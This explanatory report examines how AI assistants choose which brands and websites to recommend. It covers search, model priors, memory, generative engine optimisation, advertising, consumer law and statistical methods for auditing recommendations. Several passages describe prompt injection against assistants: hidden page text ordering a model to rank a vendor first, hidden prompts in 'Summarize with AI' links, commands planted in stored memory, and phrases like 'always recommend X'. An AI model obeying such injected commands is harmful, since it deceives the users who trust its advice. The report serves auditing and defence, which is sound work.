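# Source authority and manipulation in AI assistants' recommendations of brands, vendors and websites

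## How an AI assistant comes to recommend a company

An AI assistant is a chatbot or agent, such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Perplexity, that answers requests with a language model, often after searching the web. People use assistants to decide what to buy. When someone asks for a mattress, a payroll provider or a hotel, the assistant replies with a few names, some reasons and often some links. A company's name in the answer is a mention and a link to a web page is a citation, and an answer can contain one without the other.

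Surveys give a rough idea of how many people shop with AI. In autumn 2026, YouGov found that 34% of holiday shoppers planned to use AI for Black Friday and Cyber Monday (KPRC AM 950, *More Consumers Considering Using AI For Holiday Shopping*, 2026). In a Bank of America survey, 72% of Americans did not plan to use AI for their holiday shopping (Sataua, *Tech companies want AI to shop for you*, 2026). Both figures cover only plans for holiday shopping, so they don't measure actual use or business purchases.

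An AI assistant may recommend a company because its product is good, because a respected publication praised it, or because the company's name appeared often in the model's training data. It may also do so because somebody paid for fake reviews or hid a command in a web page. The answer may look the same in all these cases, so anyone who wants to tell them apart has to start with how assistants put answers together.

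### From the question to the answer

The owner of a small architecture firm might ask an AI assistant which proposal software to buy. Firms use this software to assemble bids for new projects, and many of the vendors are small and little known. In *What Drives AI Citations*, Chen and Koudas (2026) studied how assistants answer questions about this market and, for contrast, about American home internet providers.

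The first step is deciding whether to search the web. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may search on its own when a question would benefit from current information, or the user can turn search on manually. Without a search, an assistant draws the company names in its answer from what the model learned in training and what the user has told it.

If the assistant does search, it usually converts the question into its own search queries rather than sending the user's words, a step known as query rewriting. The architect's question might become "proposal software architecture firms 2026" and "AEC proposal software pricing small firm" (AEC stands for architecture, engineering and construction). Google calls its version query fan-out, in which a model generates several related queries at once. In an example from Google's guide for website owners, a user wants to fix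 a weedy lawn, and the system might search for "best herbicides for lawns" and "how to prevent weeds in lawn".

An assistant can search in several rounds. OpenAI describes a first query about a class of cancer drugs and, after the results come back, a narrower one that names a particular compound. Chen and Koudas observed that, for proposal software, ChatGPT often gets vendors' names from the first round of results. ChatGPT also rewrites the question each time, so two architects who type the same sentence on the same day can trigger quite different searches.

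Retrieval is the step in which the search returns the pages that the model may read. A search system works from an index, a stored record of pages that a program called a crawler has visited. A website that blocks the crawler is excluded at this step, however good its contents. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical design. A fast pass, for instance by keywords, narrows the index to a manageable set of candidates. A finer comparison then ranks them. The system turns the query and each candidate page into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the text, and measures how close the two vectors are. The model receives the top-ranked pages.

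Ranking seldom depends only on how closely a page's meaning matches the query. Search engines have long weighed links from other websites and other signs of a publisher's standing, and Google states that its AI features rely on the same core ranking systems as ordinary search. OpenAI discloses less. It says ChatGPT ranks results by "multiple factors" intended to help users find relevant and reliable information, but it does not list them.

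The model then reads text from the retrieved pages along with the question and writes its answer. Engineers call this combination of search and writing retrieval-augmented generation, or grounding. The model names three or four vendors, gives a reason for each and links to some of the pages.

When a question suggests that the user wants to shop, ChatGPT may show a row of consumer products with pictures and prices. OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* lists what goes into the selection: price and description data from merchants and other providers, other third-party content, OpenAI's product and safety policies, and responses that the model generated before it considered any new search results. ChatGPT may also summarise reviews from public websites, but OpenAI does not verify the reviews.

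### The model prior and stored memory

Those responses from before the search come from what researchers call the model prior, which is whatever the model already associates with a brand or website before it reads any page. If a great many of the texts a language model learned from pair one vendor's name with winning bids, the model can produce that name when somebody asks about proposals, without searching. The association may reflect a good product, but it may equally reflect a large advertising budget or a long history. It can also be out of date, since the training text ends at some point in the past.

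The prior still influences recommendations after a search begins. Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT adds brands from its prior to its own search queries and favours websites it would have named unprompted. A famous company can therefore enter an answer through the prior or the search results, while a small vendor of proposal software depends mostly on the search finding pages that name it.

Stored memory, like the model's prior, is in place before the user asks a question, but it belongs to one user's account, whereas the prior is the same for everyone who uses the model. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists the possible sources of memory as past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. The user can ask ChatGPT to remember something, but OpenAI also describes a background process that compiles memories from the chat history without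 a request.

Memory can change a recommendation when the assistant rewrites the user's query and when it chooses what to suggest. In OpenAI's example of rewriting, a user who once mentioned being vegan and living in San Francisco asks for nearby restaurants, and ChatGPT searches for good vegan restaurants in San Francisco. In its example of choosing, ChatGPT may leave clown costumes out of its suggestions for a dog if the owner has said they dislike clowns. Similarly, an architect who complained about a vendor's support may later find that vendor missing from the suggestions. This is not improper, but a colleague who asks the same question from another account may get a different list.

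### Optimising for search engines and for assistants

Companies have wanted to influence search results for as long as search engines have sent them customers. Search engine optimisation (SEO) is the practice of changing web content so that search engines rank it higher. Practitioners work on the signals the engines are thought to use, such as the words on the page, the links to it and the quality of the text.

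Generative engine optimization (GEO), also called generative search optimization or answer engine optimization, is the practice of changing web content so that AI assistants mention or cite it more often. Like SEO, GEO has to get the content retrieved, but it also has to make the model more likely to name the brand once the content has been retrieved.

Several firms sell services meant to get brands into AI assistants' answers, and Wen and colleagues reconstructed the usual workflow from the firms' own websites and blogs. The firm uses a language model to generate many versions of the questions customers might ask, then drafts text to match each one. It publishes the drafts on the client's website and on outside platforms that assistants often cite, such as Reddit, and repeatedly queries the assistants to check whether they mention the brand. Such work can become manipulation, but much of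 it is ordinary marketing that also helps customers, as when a vendor publishes a clear page about proposals for architects.

People in the trade disagree about how new GEO is. Search Engine Journal quoted the first version of Google's guide, which Google (2026) announced in May, as describing optimisation for AI search as "still SEO". Later versions lack that sentence but keep the advice. Google tells website owners that they need no special files or markup for its AI features, and that chasing inauthentic mentions across the web "isn't as helpful as it might seem". Google has an interest in discouraging the practice, and its guidance covers only Google Search. Other assistants may rank pages differently; Chen and Koudas found that the pages ChatGPT retrieves seldom appear among the top results of Google or Bing.

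### Where each influence enters

The table places the main influences on a recommendation at the steps where they can act, with the architect's question as the example.

| Influence | Where it enters | In the architect's case |
|---|---|---|
| Product facts | Reading; product data for shopping results | A vendor's page gives a price within the firm's budget |
| Page relevance | Retrieval and ranking | A page on proposals for architects closely matches the rewritten queries |
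| Source authority | Ranking; the model's choice among pages | A trade magazine's review outranks one on an unknown blog |
| Familiarity of a brand | Query rewriting; the written answer | The model puts a well-known vendor into its own search |
| Planted content | Retrieval and reading; later, perhaps, training | A vendor secretly pays for an "independent" comparison |
| Injected instructions | The request, stored memory or reading | Hidden text on a page orders the model to rank one vendor first |
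| Paid placement | Beside the answer | A labelled advertisement appears below the list |

Source authority and familiarity are easy to confuse because the same websites often have both. Source authority is the standing that gives reason to trust what a website or publisher puts out, regardless of how well a particular page fits a question. A magazine that tests software and corrects its mistakes has source authority. Familiarity means only that the name was common in the training text. If a model picks the magazine's page over an equally useful one elsewhere, the choice alone does not show whether the magazine's record or its familiar name led to it.

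Planted content is text that somebody publishes to promote a brand while concealing who wrote it, who paid for it or that its claims are invented. It reaches the model the same way an honest review does. A made-up comparison of proposal tools, written to fit the questions that architects ask, scores as highly relevant in the vector comparison, and the model can judge it only by its text and by what the model learned in training. If the page stays online long enough, a developer may also collect it as training text, and a later model could then learn the invented claim.

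An injected instruction is a command to the model rather than an argument for a product. It is placed in a page, a link or a stored memory, and the user never intended to give it. Such commands can work because the model receives the user's question and the page text in one stream and cannot reliably separate information from instructions. Wen and colleagues cite a Microsoft report on "Summarize with AI" links that contained hidden prompts to steer assistants towards particular companies. A command that ends up in stored memory can affect answers weeks after the user has closed the page it came from.

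Paid placement is the most visible influence. OpenAI began testing advertisements in the United States on 9 February 2026. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* states that they are labeled and appear below the answer, only on the Free and Go plans. It also states that a system separate from the chat model selects them, partly by relevance and partly by what advertisers bid. According to OpenAI, advertisers cannot shape or rank the answer, and the model cannot see the advertisements by default. If so, an advertisement for a vendor does not explain why the same vendor appears in the answer. Users can check the label and position of an advertisement, but they have to rely on OpenAI's statement that the systems are separate.

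Despite OpenAI's separation, a vendor can still pay to influence recommendations by funding articles and forum posts, which the assistant may then retrieve like any other page. The resulting recommendation carries no label, because the payment was made elsewhere and the assistant has no record of it. Wen and colleagues count this undisclosed commercial influence among the main risks of GEO.

### Why a citation does not show the cause

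Most people would click the link beside a surprising recommendation, which is a sensible start. The link shows which page the assistant offered as support, but that page may not be the reason for the recommendation.

A planted article could influence the answer to the architect's question without appearing in it. The model's first search returns a list of the ten best proposal tools, written by someone whom a vendor paid. The model finds the vendor's name in the list and searches for it, which brings up the vendor's own product page. It then recommends the vendor and links to that page. The architect clicks, finds an official website with accurate prices, and is satisfied. This sequence is hypothetical, but each part of it fits ordinary behaviour. ChatGPT reads far more pages than it cites, and Chen and Koudas found that it often consults list articles and rarely cites them.

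An assistant may cite a page that did not influence its choice of vendor. If the vendor is famous, the model might have named it anyway because of what it learned in training, with the page adding only a link. Some citations do not support the sentence they accompany, and OpenAI warns that search results and citations "can be incomplete, outdated, or incorrect". ChatGPT may also list the past chats or saved memories it used, but OpenAI notes that this list may not show every factor that shaped a response.

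Tannenbaum (2026), in *From Prompt to Recommendation*, offers a compact way to keep these things apart. Tannenbaum works for Aiso, a company that sells measurements of how brands appear in AI answers, and presents the formula as a memory aid rather than a description of any real system:

AI visibility ≈ Match × Exposure × Selection + Prior

Match means that some page answers the request. Exposure means that the assistant's search brings up evidence for the brand, and selection means that the model, given that evidence, puts the brand in the answer. The three multiply because a brand cannot reach the answer through search if any one of them fails. Even a page that answers the request perfectly has no effect if the search never returns it. The prior is a separate term because a brand can appear with no visible evidence. A citation is a sign of exposure, but it does not show how much the page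 contributed to selection or whether the prior alone would have been enough.

A page is a cause of a recommendation if the answer would have been different without it. If five retrieved pages all praise the same vendor, removing the one the assistant cited may not change the recommendation. Removing an uncited page may change it if that page was the only source of the vendor's name. The answer and its links don't show which pages mattered, so finding out requires removing the page, or any other suspected cause, and running the request again.

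## Deciding what counts as manipulation

An auditor can remove a page and run the request again to show that the page caused a recommendation, but this doesn't show whether anyone did something wrong. Suppose an assistant recommended a proposal tool to an architect because of one article. The article might be an honest review, or the vendor might have paid for it. Two auditors who agree on every fact can still report very different amounts of manipulation if one counts every page written with assistants in mind and the other counts only lies. An auditor therefore has to define manipulation before counting it. The auditor also has to define authority, which people often treat as the opposite of manipulation.

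### Four meanings of authority

People who work in search use "authority" for several properties of a website. One is reputation, the trust a publisher has earned from people who know its record. Another is the number and standing of other websites that link to the site. People also use the word for its authors' expertise in the subject, or merely for a model's familiarity with the site's name.

A national newspaper usually has all of these. A retired architect who tests proposal software and publishes the results on a personal blog has expertise but few links. Someone who buys an expired domain gets the links its previous owners earned, even though those people are no longer involved. Google forbids buying and reusing expired domains mainly to manipulate search rankings, and gives the example of casino content on a former elementary school's site.

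Microsoft's *How Bing delivers search results* (2025) mixes several of these meanings of authority. Microsoft treats authority as part of a page's "quality and credibility", which it lists second among its ranking factors, after relevance. It judges a site's reputation by which kinds of websites link to it, so a well-known news site outranks a new blog. But it also considers whether the site separates fact from opinion, and whether it reports first-hand or credits its sources. The retired architect would do badly on links but well on first-hand reporting.

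An auditor should reserve "source authority" for reputation and expertise, because only those give a reader reason to trust a site. Links are evidence of reputation, but poor evidence if somebody bought them. Links are also not necessary for influence. According to PPC Land (2026), the marketing agency Reboot Online showed in 2025 that content on expired domains with very low domain ratings, a score used in SEO, could influence ChatGPT and Perplexity within days.

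### Four tests for manipulation

Under a deception test, content is manipulative if it misleads people about who wrote it, who paid for it or whether its claims are true. This is close to the everyday meaning of manipulation, and an auditor can often check for it by tracing an author or looking up a cited study. But a truthful page can pass this test and still contain a hidden command to the model.

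A second test is whether the text is addressed to the model rather than to people. A sentence that orders the model to rank one vendor first contains no evidence for a human reader to evaluate. But nearly all GEO is written with the model in mind. PPC Land, summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes the methods of Evan Bailyn, whose firm First Page Sage plants what it calls a "brand authority statement" on at least ten websites, typically owned by its other clients. Putting the phrase "highest-rated for sciatica" on several company blogs can be enough to make a hot tub ChatGPT's first answer for sciatica. Anyone can read the phrase, but it is written mainly for the model. A test broad enough to catch it would also catch a vendor who rewrites a heading so that assistants can find the price. The deception test works better in this case, because an auditor can check whether the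 ratings exist and find out why those blogs mention the hot tub.

Platforms' rules differ between companies, change over time, and can even differ by country for the same page. Breach of those rules is therefore a less objective test of manipulation than it seems, even though the rules are public.

The last test is whether the recommendation harms the user's choice, leaving them with a product they would not have chosen had they known how the recommendation came about. Aleyda Solis, founder of the SEO agency Orainti, draws a related distinction between optimising brands for answers in which they deserve to appear and optimising brands that don't deserve to. Harm to choice is probably what users care about most, but to test for it an auditor would have to know which product was best for each user. The test would also excuse a good company that buys fake reviews.

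The tests disagree on several common cases.

| Case | Deception | Addresses the model | Breaks a platform's rules | Harms the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear page written to match common questions | No | Partly, but it serves readers too | No | Unlikely |
| Company's own ranking with itself first | Only if it poses as independent or invents its tests | No | Google has no rule that names it | Possibly, if the assistant omits who made the ranking |
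| Undisclosed paid review | Yes, about payment | No | At Google, if it contains an unmarked paid link | Possibly, even if accurate |
| Invented clinical trial | Yes, about facts | No | Probably, as false information about a product | Likely |
| Promotional post on a respected forum | Yes, if the writer hides a tie to the vendor | Usually not | At Google, if it is spam | Depends on the product |
| Text hidden from human readers | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes at Google, if the aim is to manipulate | Depends on the text |

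The self-made ranking is the hardest of these to classify. A vendor that publishes "The ten best proposal tools" on its own website under its own name has an obvious interest that readers can take into account. If it invents test scores or attributes the list to someone who sounds independent, it deceives them. But an assistant can make even the honest version misleading if it reports that the vendor's tool "ranks first" without mentioning who did the ranking, because users then can't tell that the source is biased.

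Some hidden text has a legitimate purpose. Web pages often contain material that most visitors never see, such as image descriptions for blind users, and Google expressly allows text that only screen readers can reach. White text on a white background has no such purpose. Even if the text is true, the publisher has hidden it from the people the assistant is supposed to be advising.

For an audit, the most workable definition combines the first two tests. Content is manipulative if it conceals its author, its funding or the fact that its claims are invented, or if it influences the model without the user's knowledge, through hidden text or commands the user did not intend. The first part covers planted content and the second covers injected instructions. By this definition, the clear page and the signed self-ranking are not manipulative. The undisclosed paid review, the invented trial and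 the hidden text are, and so is the forum post if its author hides a tie to the vendor.

An auditor should still record rule breaches and harm, but in separate columns, because they help determine what to do about a page and how serious the case is. The auditor should also distinguish "invented" claims from "unsupported" ones, because failing to find a clinical trial does not prove that nobody ran it.

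### What the platforms prohibit

Google's definition of spam now includes attempts to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) reports that Google made this clarification on 15 May 2026 and added no new rules. A company that hides text from visitors therefore breaks the same rule whether it wants to rank higher in the ordinary results or appear in the AI summary.

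Many of Google's rules depend on purpose. Generating many pages is abuse if the primary aim is to manipulate rankings and the pages do not help users, whether a person or an AI wrote them. Google allows paid links if the website marks them as sponsored or tells search engines not to follow them. Without either marking, even a link posted in exchange for a free product counts as link spam. Google also prohibits scams that display false information about a business or service. No rule names fake reviews or self-made rankings, but Google reserves the right to act against any spam it detects.

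Google enforces its site reputation policy differently by region. The policy covers articles by outsiders that a website publishes mainly because the site already ranks well. Google's example is a medical site with an advertising page about the "best casinos". Outside the European Economic Area, Google may penalise such a page after human review. Inside it, Google applies no penalty but may rank that part of the site separately. An auditor who relied only on rule-breaking to identify manipulation would therefore have to treat the same casino page differently in Chicago and in Berlin.

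Microsoft rewrote its guidelines for website owners in February 2026 to cover its Copilot assistant as well as Bing. According to Search Engine Journal, they now name GEO as a legitimate practice and advise owners to state facts directly and keep each page to one topic. They also prohibit "artificially engineered language" designed to trigger citations, which might well describe Bailyn's repeated phrases. Prompt injection, the engineers' term for injected instructions, now has a full section, while an earlier version quoted in Search Engine Land's *Prompt injection added to Bing Webmaster Guidelines* covered it in two sentences. According to the new introduction, reproduced in Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Updates Bing Webmaster Guidelines (A Bit)* (2026), offenders may lose visibility in Bing, become less eligible as sources for AI answers or disappear from the index.

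OpenAI gives website owners much less guidance. *Publishers and Developers*, its question-and-answer page, says that any public website can appear in ChatGPT search and explains how to allow OpenAI's crawler, but sets no rule against manipulation. OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that it takes steps to detect and disrupt low-credibility sources and suspected covert influence. Without published criteria, an outsider can't determine whether a particular page breaks OpenAI's rules.

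Google's spam policy also forbids automated queries to its search engine without express permission, so an auditor's script that submits the same shopping question a thousand times may violate it.

### What consumer law requires

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's rule on consumer reviews and testimonials took effect in October 2024. It bars businesses from writing, buying or selling reviews by people who do not exist or never used the product, and from paying for reviews on condition that they are positive. It also bars a company from presenting a website it controls as a source of independent reviews of its own product category. That provision would cover a vendor that ranks its own product on a disguised website, but not one that publishes the ranking under its own name. The Commission's EndorsementGuides advise reviewers to disclose any payment or other connection that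 readers would not expect and that could affect how they judge the review.

The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lists practices that are always unfair, including submitting or commissioning false consumer reviews, posing as a consumer, and paying for editorial content without making the payment clear. It also prohibits providing search results without disclosing payments for a higher ranking. This rule might apply to an assistant's list of products, but it concerns payments to whoever provides the results, and a vendor that plants an article pays somebody else.

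The United Kingdom's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has a similar blacklist, whose provisions on reviews came into force in April 2025. It covers both fake reviews and genuine reviews that conceal an incentive, so an undisclosed paid review is unlawful even if the reviewer liked the product. The Act also applies to firms that offer to write or arrange such reviews for others.

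China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law forbids false or misleading promotion, including false claims about user reviews. It also forbids organising fake reviews for another business. Under China's 2023 Internet advertising measures, a product review or a post about personal experience must be labelled "advertisement" if it promotes goods and includes a way to buy them.

The European and British blacklists protect consumers, so the architecture firm, which buys its software for business, would have to rely on other laws about misleading advertising. A larger gap is that these laws mostly require the vendor or reviewer to put a disclosure on the page, and the assistant may leave it out. If a reviewer labels an article as sponsored and the assistant summarises it without the label, the vendor and reviewer have complied with the law, but the user doesn't learn about the payment.

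### When a trusted site carries a planted page

An authoritative website can contain manipulative pages, because authority is a property of the site as a whole. For example, a vendor's employee might pose as a satisfied architect on a forum where real architects have exchanged good advice for years. Because the forum is trusted, the search system may return the post and the model may treat it as reliable.

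Google says its systems generally treat a new page as matching the quality of the other pages on the same domain. This is sensible for a magazine that edits everything it publishes, but it also gives outsiders a reason to get their text onto a good site, where it benefits from a presumption of quality that it would lack on an unknown one. In one of Google's examples, a globally known business publication hosts an article about CBD oils that has no named author and was copied from a marketplace that sells them.

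A trusted host is also what GEO firms seek when, as Wen and colleagues describe, they post on platforms that assistants often cite.

In the forum case, both the site's standing and the deception may have caused the recommendation. Someone had to write the false post for the search to return it, and the search might not have returned it without the forum's standing. An auditor should therefore rate the host and the page separately. Because both factors can contribute to the same recommendation, the share of recommendations due to authority and the share due to manipulation can add up to more than 100%.

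### Is GEO ordinary marketing?

Many marketers regard GEO as the latest form of an old and mostly respectable job. Much of Microsoft's advice, such as putting essential information near the top of a page, would help human readers just as much. Dan Houy, who founded the tracking tool Lorelight, closed it in October 2025 after concluding that the brands most visible in AI answers had earned their visibility through good content, press coverage and real expertise. In his shutdown announcement, quoted by PPC Land, he said there was "no secret formula". This is one founder's reading of one product's data, but it fits one of Bailyn's failures. A client wanted ChatGPT to present the company as based outside China, and Bailyn could do nothing because major media had already reported where it came from.

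That protection is weaker for companies that few journalists cover. Nick Koudas, a professor of computer science at the University of Toronto, compares a model to a human expert who is harder to sway on a familiar subject. Bailyn's clients are often obscure makers of products like industrial fittings, and their buyers have little independent reporting to consult.

Wen and colleagues argue in their position paper that GEO creates risks which existing rules do not address. They accept that it can be harmless. In their account, honest and malicious practitioners pursue the same objective, which in slightly simplified notation is to maximise

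J = E[U(q, t; C(q))]

Here q is a question that users might ask about a topic or product t, and C(q) is the set of pages the model reads before answering. U measures how much the product gains in rank or exposure, and E is the average over the likely questions. Honest practitioners maximise J while keeping their claims true and verifiable. Malicious ones drop that constraint and use fabricated statistics, fake endorsements or commands such as "always recommend X".

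This distinction leaves out paid reviews that are accurate in every detail but hide the payment. Such a review would meet a requirement of truth and verifiability, yet it is the undisclosed commercial influence that the researchers worry about elsewhere in the paper. They also note that commercial optimisation often works through accurate content that breaks no platform policy. A definition of manipulation therefore has to cover concealed payment as well as falsehood.

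They also expect the problem to be self-reinforcing. If hidden promotion works better than labelled advertising, companies that disclose their payments will lose business to those that don't, and more of them will start hiding their payments. The argument resembles George Akerlof's account of the used-car market, in which sellers of good cars withdraw because buyers cannot tell good cars from bad. It is plausible, but the paper does not measure how many recommendations contain hidden promotion. Its examples of harm include a 2026 Chinese case, recorded by the OECD's AI incident monitor, in which models allegedly recommended fictitious or poor products.

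The researchers' other main concern is that users cannot contest a recommendation. Users see the pages an assistant cites but not the ones it passed over, and small changes can decide whether a page is cited. If the model reads only the top ten results, a page that moves from eleventh to tenth goes from having no influence to possibly having a lot. In a small test, the researchers gave seven OpenAI and Gemini models 30 pairs of questions, each an original and a paraphrase. With the Gemini models, every paraphrase changed the set of websites cited. This instability would help a manipulator, but the test did not involve any manipulation.

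To address hidden payments, Wen and colleagues propose that assistants put a label in any answer that relies on a page with clear commercial signals, such as affiliate links or sponsorship markup. Critics reply that such labels would often be wrong and would make people distrust accurate information. Wen and colleagues answer that assistants should label only the clearest cases. This would help when a review discloses its commercial ties but the assistant's summary omits the disclosure. It would do little about planted content, because a vendor that conceals a payment is unlikely to add sponsorship markup to the page.

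### Paid placement as a separate cause

A labelled advertisement inside an assistant is also commercial influence, but it does not conceal its nature, so it falls outside the definition of manipulation. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) repeats the company's promise that advertisements do not affect answers. Microsoft makes a similar promise about Bing, where companies can buy labelled advertisements but cannot pay for a better place in the ordinary results.

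The way ChatGPT selects advertisements has become more commercial since the test began. In February 2026 OpenAI wrote that, among several advertisers, it would show the most relevant one first. Its guide for advertisers now describes a second-price auction, in which the winner's price depends on the runner-up's bid. The auction is weighted by relevance, so a more relevant advertisement can beat a higher bid. Advertisers can also supply hints about the conversations they want to appear in.

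EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes the separation in more detail. One language model reads the conversation and selects candidate advertisements, and an auction tool sets their placement and price. The code and models for this are separate from those that write the answer. This supports OpenAI's promise, but it is a description of the company's design, not an outside test.

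An auditor will sometimes see the same vendor in the answer and in the advertisement below it. This is weak evidence that the payment affected the answer, because the assistant and the advertising system both respond to the same conversation. A question about proposal software for architects should bring up makers of proposal software in both places. OpenAI lets free users opt out of advertisements in exchange for fewer daily messages, so a better check is to compare otherwise identical accounts with and without advertisements. If the answers in both name an advertiser equally often over many runs, showing advertisements probably isn't changing the answer. The comparison would miss any favour shown to advertisers in every account.

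The boundary between advertisements and ChatGPT's own answers is becoming harder to see. According to EconoTimes, a separate model writes a neutral introduction to each advertisement, so some model-written text about a brand is now part of the paid content. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* (September 2026) announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which users can talk to after clicking an advertisement. Such an agent is likely to favour the vendor that sponsors it. An auditor who reads only the text of the conversation could mistake the agent's recommendation for ChatGPT's own, so the record has to show whether the exchange began with an ordinary question or a click on an advertisement.

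## Recording an answer and tracing it through search and memory

A surprising recommendation is easy to lose. An architect who asks about proposal software in the morning may get different vendors in the afternoon, and the publisher of the article behind the first answer can edit or delete it at any time. Before testing any explanation, an auditor should save the answer and everything the assistant shows about its sources. The record should include:

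- the question word for word, any earlier messages, and whether the conversation began with a link or an advertisement
- the assistant, the model and its settings, the country, the date and the time
- the account, with its stored memories and standing instructions
- the full answer, including citations and advertisements
- whether the assistant searched the web and, if so, its search queries and the pages that the search returned
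- a copy of each of those pages

The auditor then repeats the question in the same words, opening a new conversation each time. Other wordings are worth trying, but their answers belong in a separate batch, because Wen and colleagues found that even a paraphrase can change the citations.

The auditor then changes one condition at a time, such as the date, the country or the account. The account matters because its stored memories can affect the answer. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), a study of ChatGPT's memory, found that the system determines what is stored far more than the user does, so users may not know what their own accounts contain. The auditor should run the question in the original account, in the same account with memory switched off, and in a new account. If a vendor appears often in the first and rarely in the other two, the auditor should read the stored memories next.

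### What an assistant reveals about its search

The citation list is the easiest part of the record to get, but it leaves out most of what the model read. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the data that ChatGPT's website streams to the browser while generating an answer, which includes search queries and retrieved pages as well as citations. GPT-5.5 in its fast "Instant" setting averaged 1.45 queries and about 23 retrieved pages per answer. GPT-5.4 in its slower "Thinking" setting, tested on a smaller set of questions, averaged nearly 12 queries and about 74 pages. The stream can also be incomplete, as about a sixth of the GPT-5.3 runs had no visible queries.

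A field labelled "search results" may not list all the pages the model read. *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Mehrbod and colleagues, 2026) examined 180 ChatGPT answers bought from a commercial scraping service. Of the 604 web addresses that ChatGPT cited, only 5 appeared in the search results field. An auditor can check for this problem by counting how many cited pages appear in the field. If few do, a page's absence from the field does not show that the model didn't read it.

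Many researchers send their questions through an API, the interface that lets a program use a model directly, instead of the website. An API makes it easy to ask a question a thousand times and often returns more detail about the search, but it may not reproduce what a customer saw. Jiang and colleagues put 80 questions to ChatGPT's website and to OpenAI's API, 20 times each, and also collected Google's results. The API and Google together returned 28% of the pages that ChatGPT's website cited with GPT-5.3, and 26% with GPT-5.5. They returned pages from about half of the cited sites.

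*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) reports an even smaller overlap, with only 4% of cited addresses common to the API and the chat interface. Some of that gap is ordinary variation, because two answers from the same interface also cite different pages. But *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations, found that APIs and consumer interfaces also differ in the types of sources they combine. A result from an API is therefore evidence about the API, so an auditor investigating a customer's complaint should use the product the customer used.

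An API model may also answer without searching. In *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of mental health information, GPT-5.4 mini searched the web in 50.3% of requests. When it didn't search, it still wrote a full answer, without citations. Auditors need a record of whether the model searched to distinguish these answers from ones that drew on web pages without citing them.

### Why one answer is not a measurement

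Suppose the auditor asks the architect's question 20 times and one vendor appears in 12 of the answers. Sielinski (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, offers a statistical framework for such results. Sielinski, who works for the company IQRush, treats each answer as a random draw from all the answers the assistant might give. The vendor's 60% is then an estimate of an unknown probability. For a proportion p in n independent answers, the usual 95% confidence interval is approximately

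p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.6 and n = 20, the square root is about 0.11, and 1.96 times that is 0.21, so the interval runs from 39% to 81%. The Wilson interval, which works better in small samples, runs from 39% to 78%. If auditors repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true probability. Twenty answers are enough to show that the recommendation was not a fluke, but not enough to show that the assistant names the vendor more than half the time. The auditor would need about 92 answers to reduce the margin to 10 points either way.

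Comparisons are even less precise. Suppose the auditor removes an article from the model's input and the vendor then appears in 9 of 20 answers instead of 12. That is a fall of 15 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of 46 points to a rise of 16, so the article may have had no effect. A drop from 12 to 2 would be convincing, because the interval would run from a fall of 25 points to a fall of 75.

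A vendor's absence is just as easy to misread. According to Mehri and colleagues, a source missing from k answers in a row could still have a true appearance rate as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/k), at 95% confidence. That upper limit is 95% after one answer without the vendor, 63% after three and 14% after 20.

Sielinski uses a different method, the bootstrap, to calculate the interval for a website's share of all citations, because citations in the same answer are not independent. A computer draws answers at random from the sample, allowing repeats, until it has a new sample of the same size, then recalculates the share. It repeats this 1,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. In one sample of about 200 answers on running gear from OpenAI's SearchGPT, Tom's Guide had 9.5% of the citations (interval 5.5% to 12.5%) and Runner's World had 6.0% (4.0% to 8.0%). The intervals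 overlap so much that Tom's Guide's lead may be chance.

Most of the cited pages stayed the same while their citations rose and fell, so changes to the pages don't account for this variation. Sielinski checked this by saving the pages' text each day and comparing checksums, short codes that change whenever the text does.

A confidence interval from a single day can still mislead, because it accounts for chance variation among that day's answers but not for variation between days. On the first of nine days, National Geographic received 3.2% of Gemini's citations about bird feeders, with an interval of 2.4% to 4.2%, but its average over the nine days was 0.5%.

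### How many runs, and over how many days

In *Don't Measure Once*, Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026) separated variation within a day from change between days. They asked four assistants 32 questions from Swiss consumer markets daily for about six weeks, then repeated the questions up to ten times in quick succession. They compared pairs of source lists using the Jaccard index, the number of sources on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The index averaged 0.34 to 0.42 between consecutive days, depending on the market, and 0.32 to 0.43 between runs within 24 hours. Most of what looked like daily change would therefore also have appeared in an immediate rerun.

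Mehri and colleagues show mathematically that an auditor needs at least two runs on each date to make this distinction. Let c be the probability that a page is among the assistant's possible sources on a given day, and π the probability that the assistant then cites it in any one run. With one run a day, the auditor can estimate only the product πc, which is 0.6 both for a page with c = 1 and π = 0.6 and for one with c = 0.8 and π = 0.75. A second run on the same day separates the two cases, because when the first run cites the page, the second also cites it 60% of the time in one case and 75% in the other. In Mehri and colleagues' ChatGPT data, which covered 100 questions over six days, reruns accounted for 66% of the variance in which websites appeared, while differences between days and times of day accounted for under 4%.

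Asking more questions does not make up for having too few dates. Mehri and colleagues simulated a study with six dates and calculated intervals that ignored the differences between dates. The share of intervals that contained the true value fell from 76% with 25 questions to 16% with 1,600, because the intervals narrowed without becoming more accurate.

Schulte and colleagues recommend running each question at least seven times a day for brands and eight for sources, over two to four weeks. That may be too few runs to judge one vendor on a single day. If a vendor appears in 60% of answers, the formula above gives a margin of error of 36 percentage points after seven runs. Schulte and colleagues estimate a smaller error, probably because many brands almost always or almost never appear.

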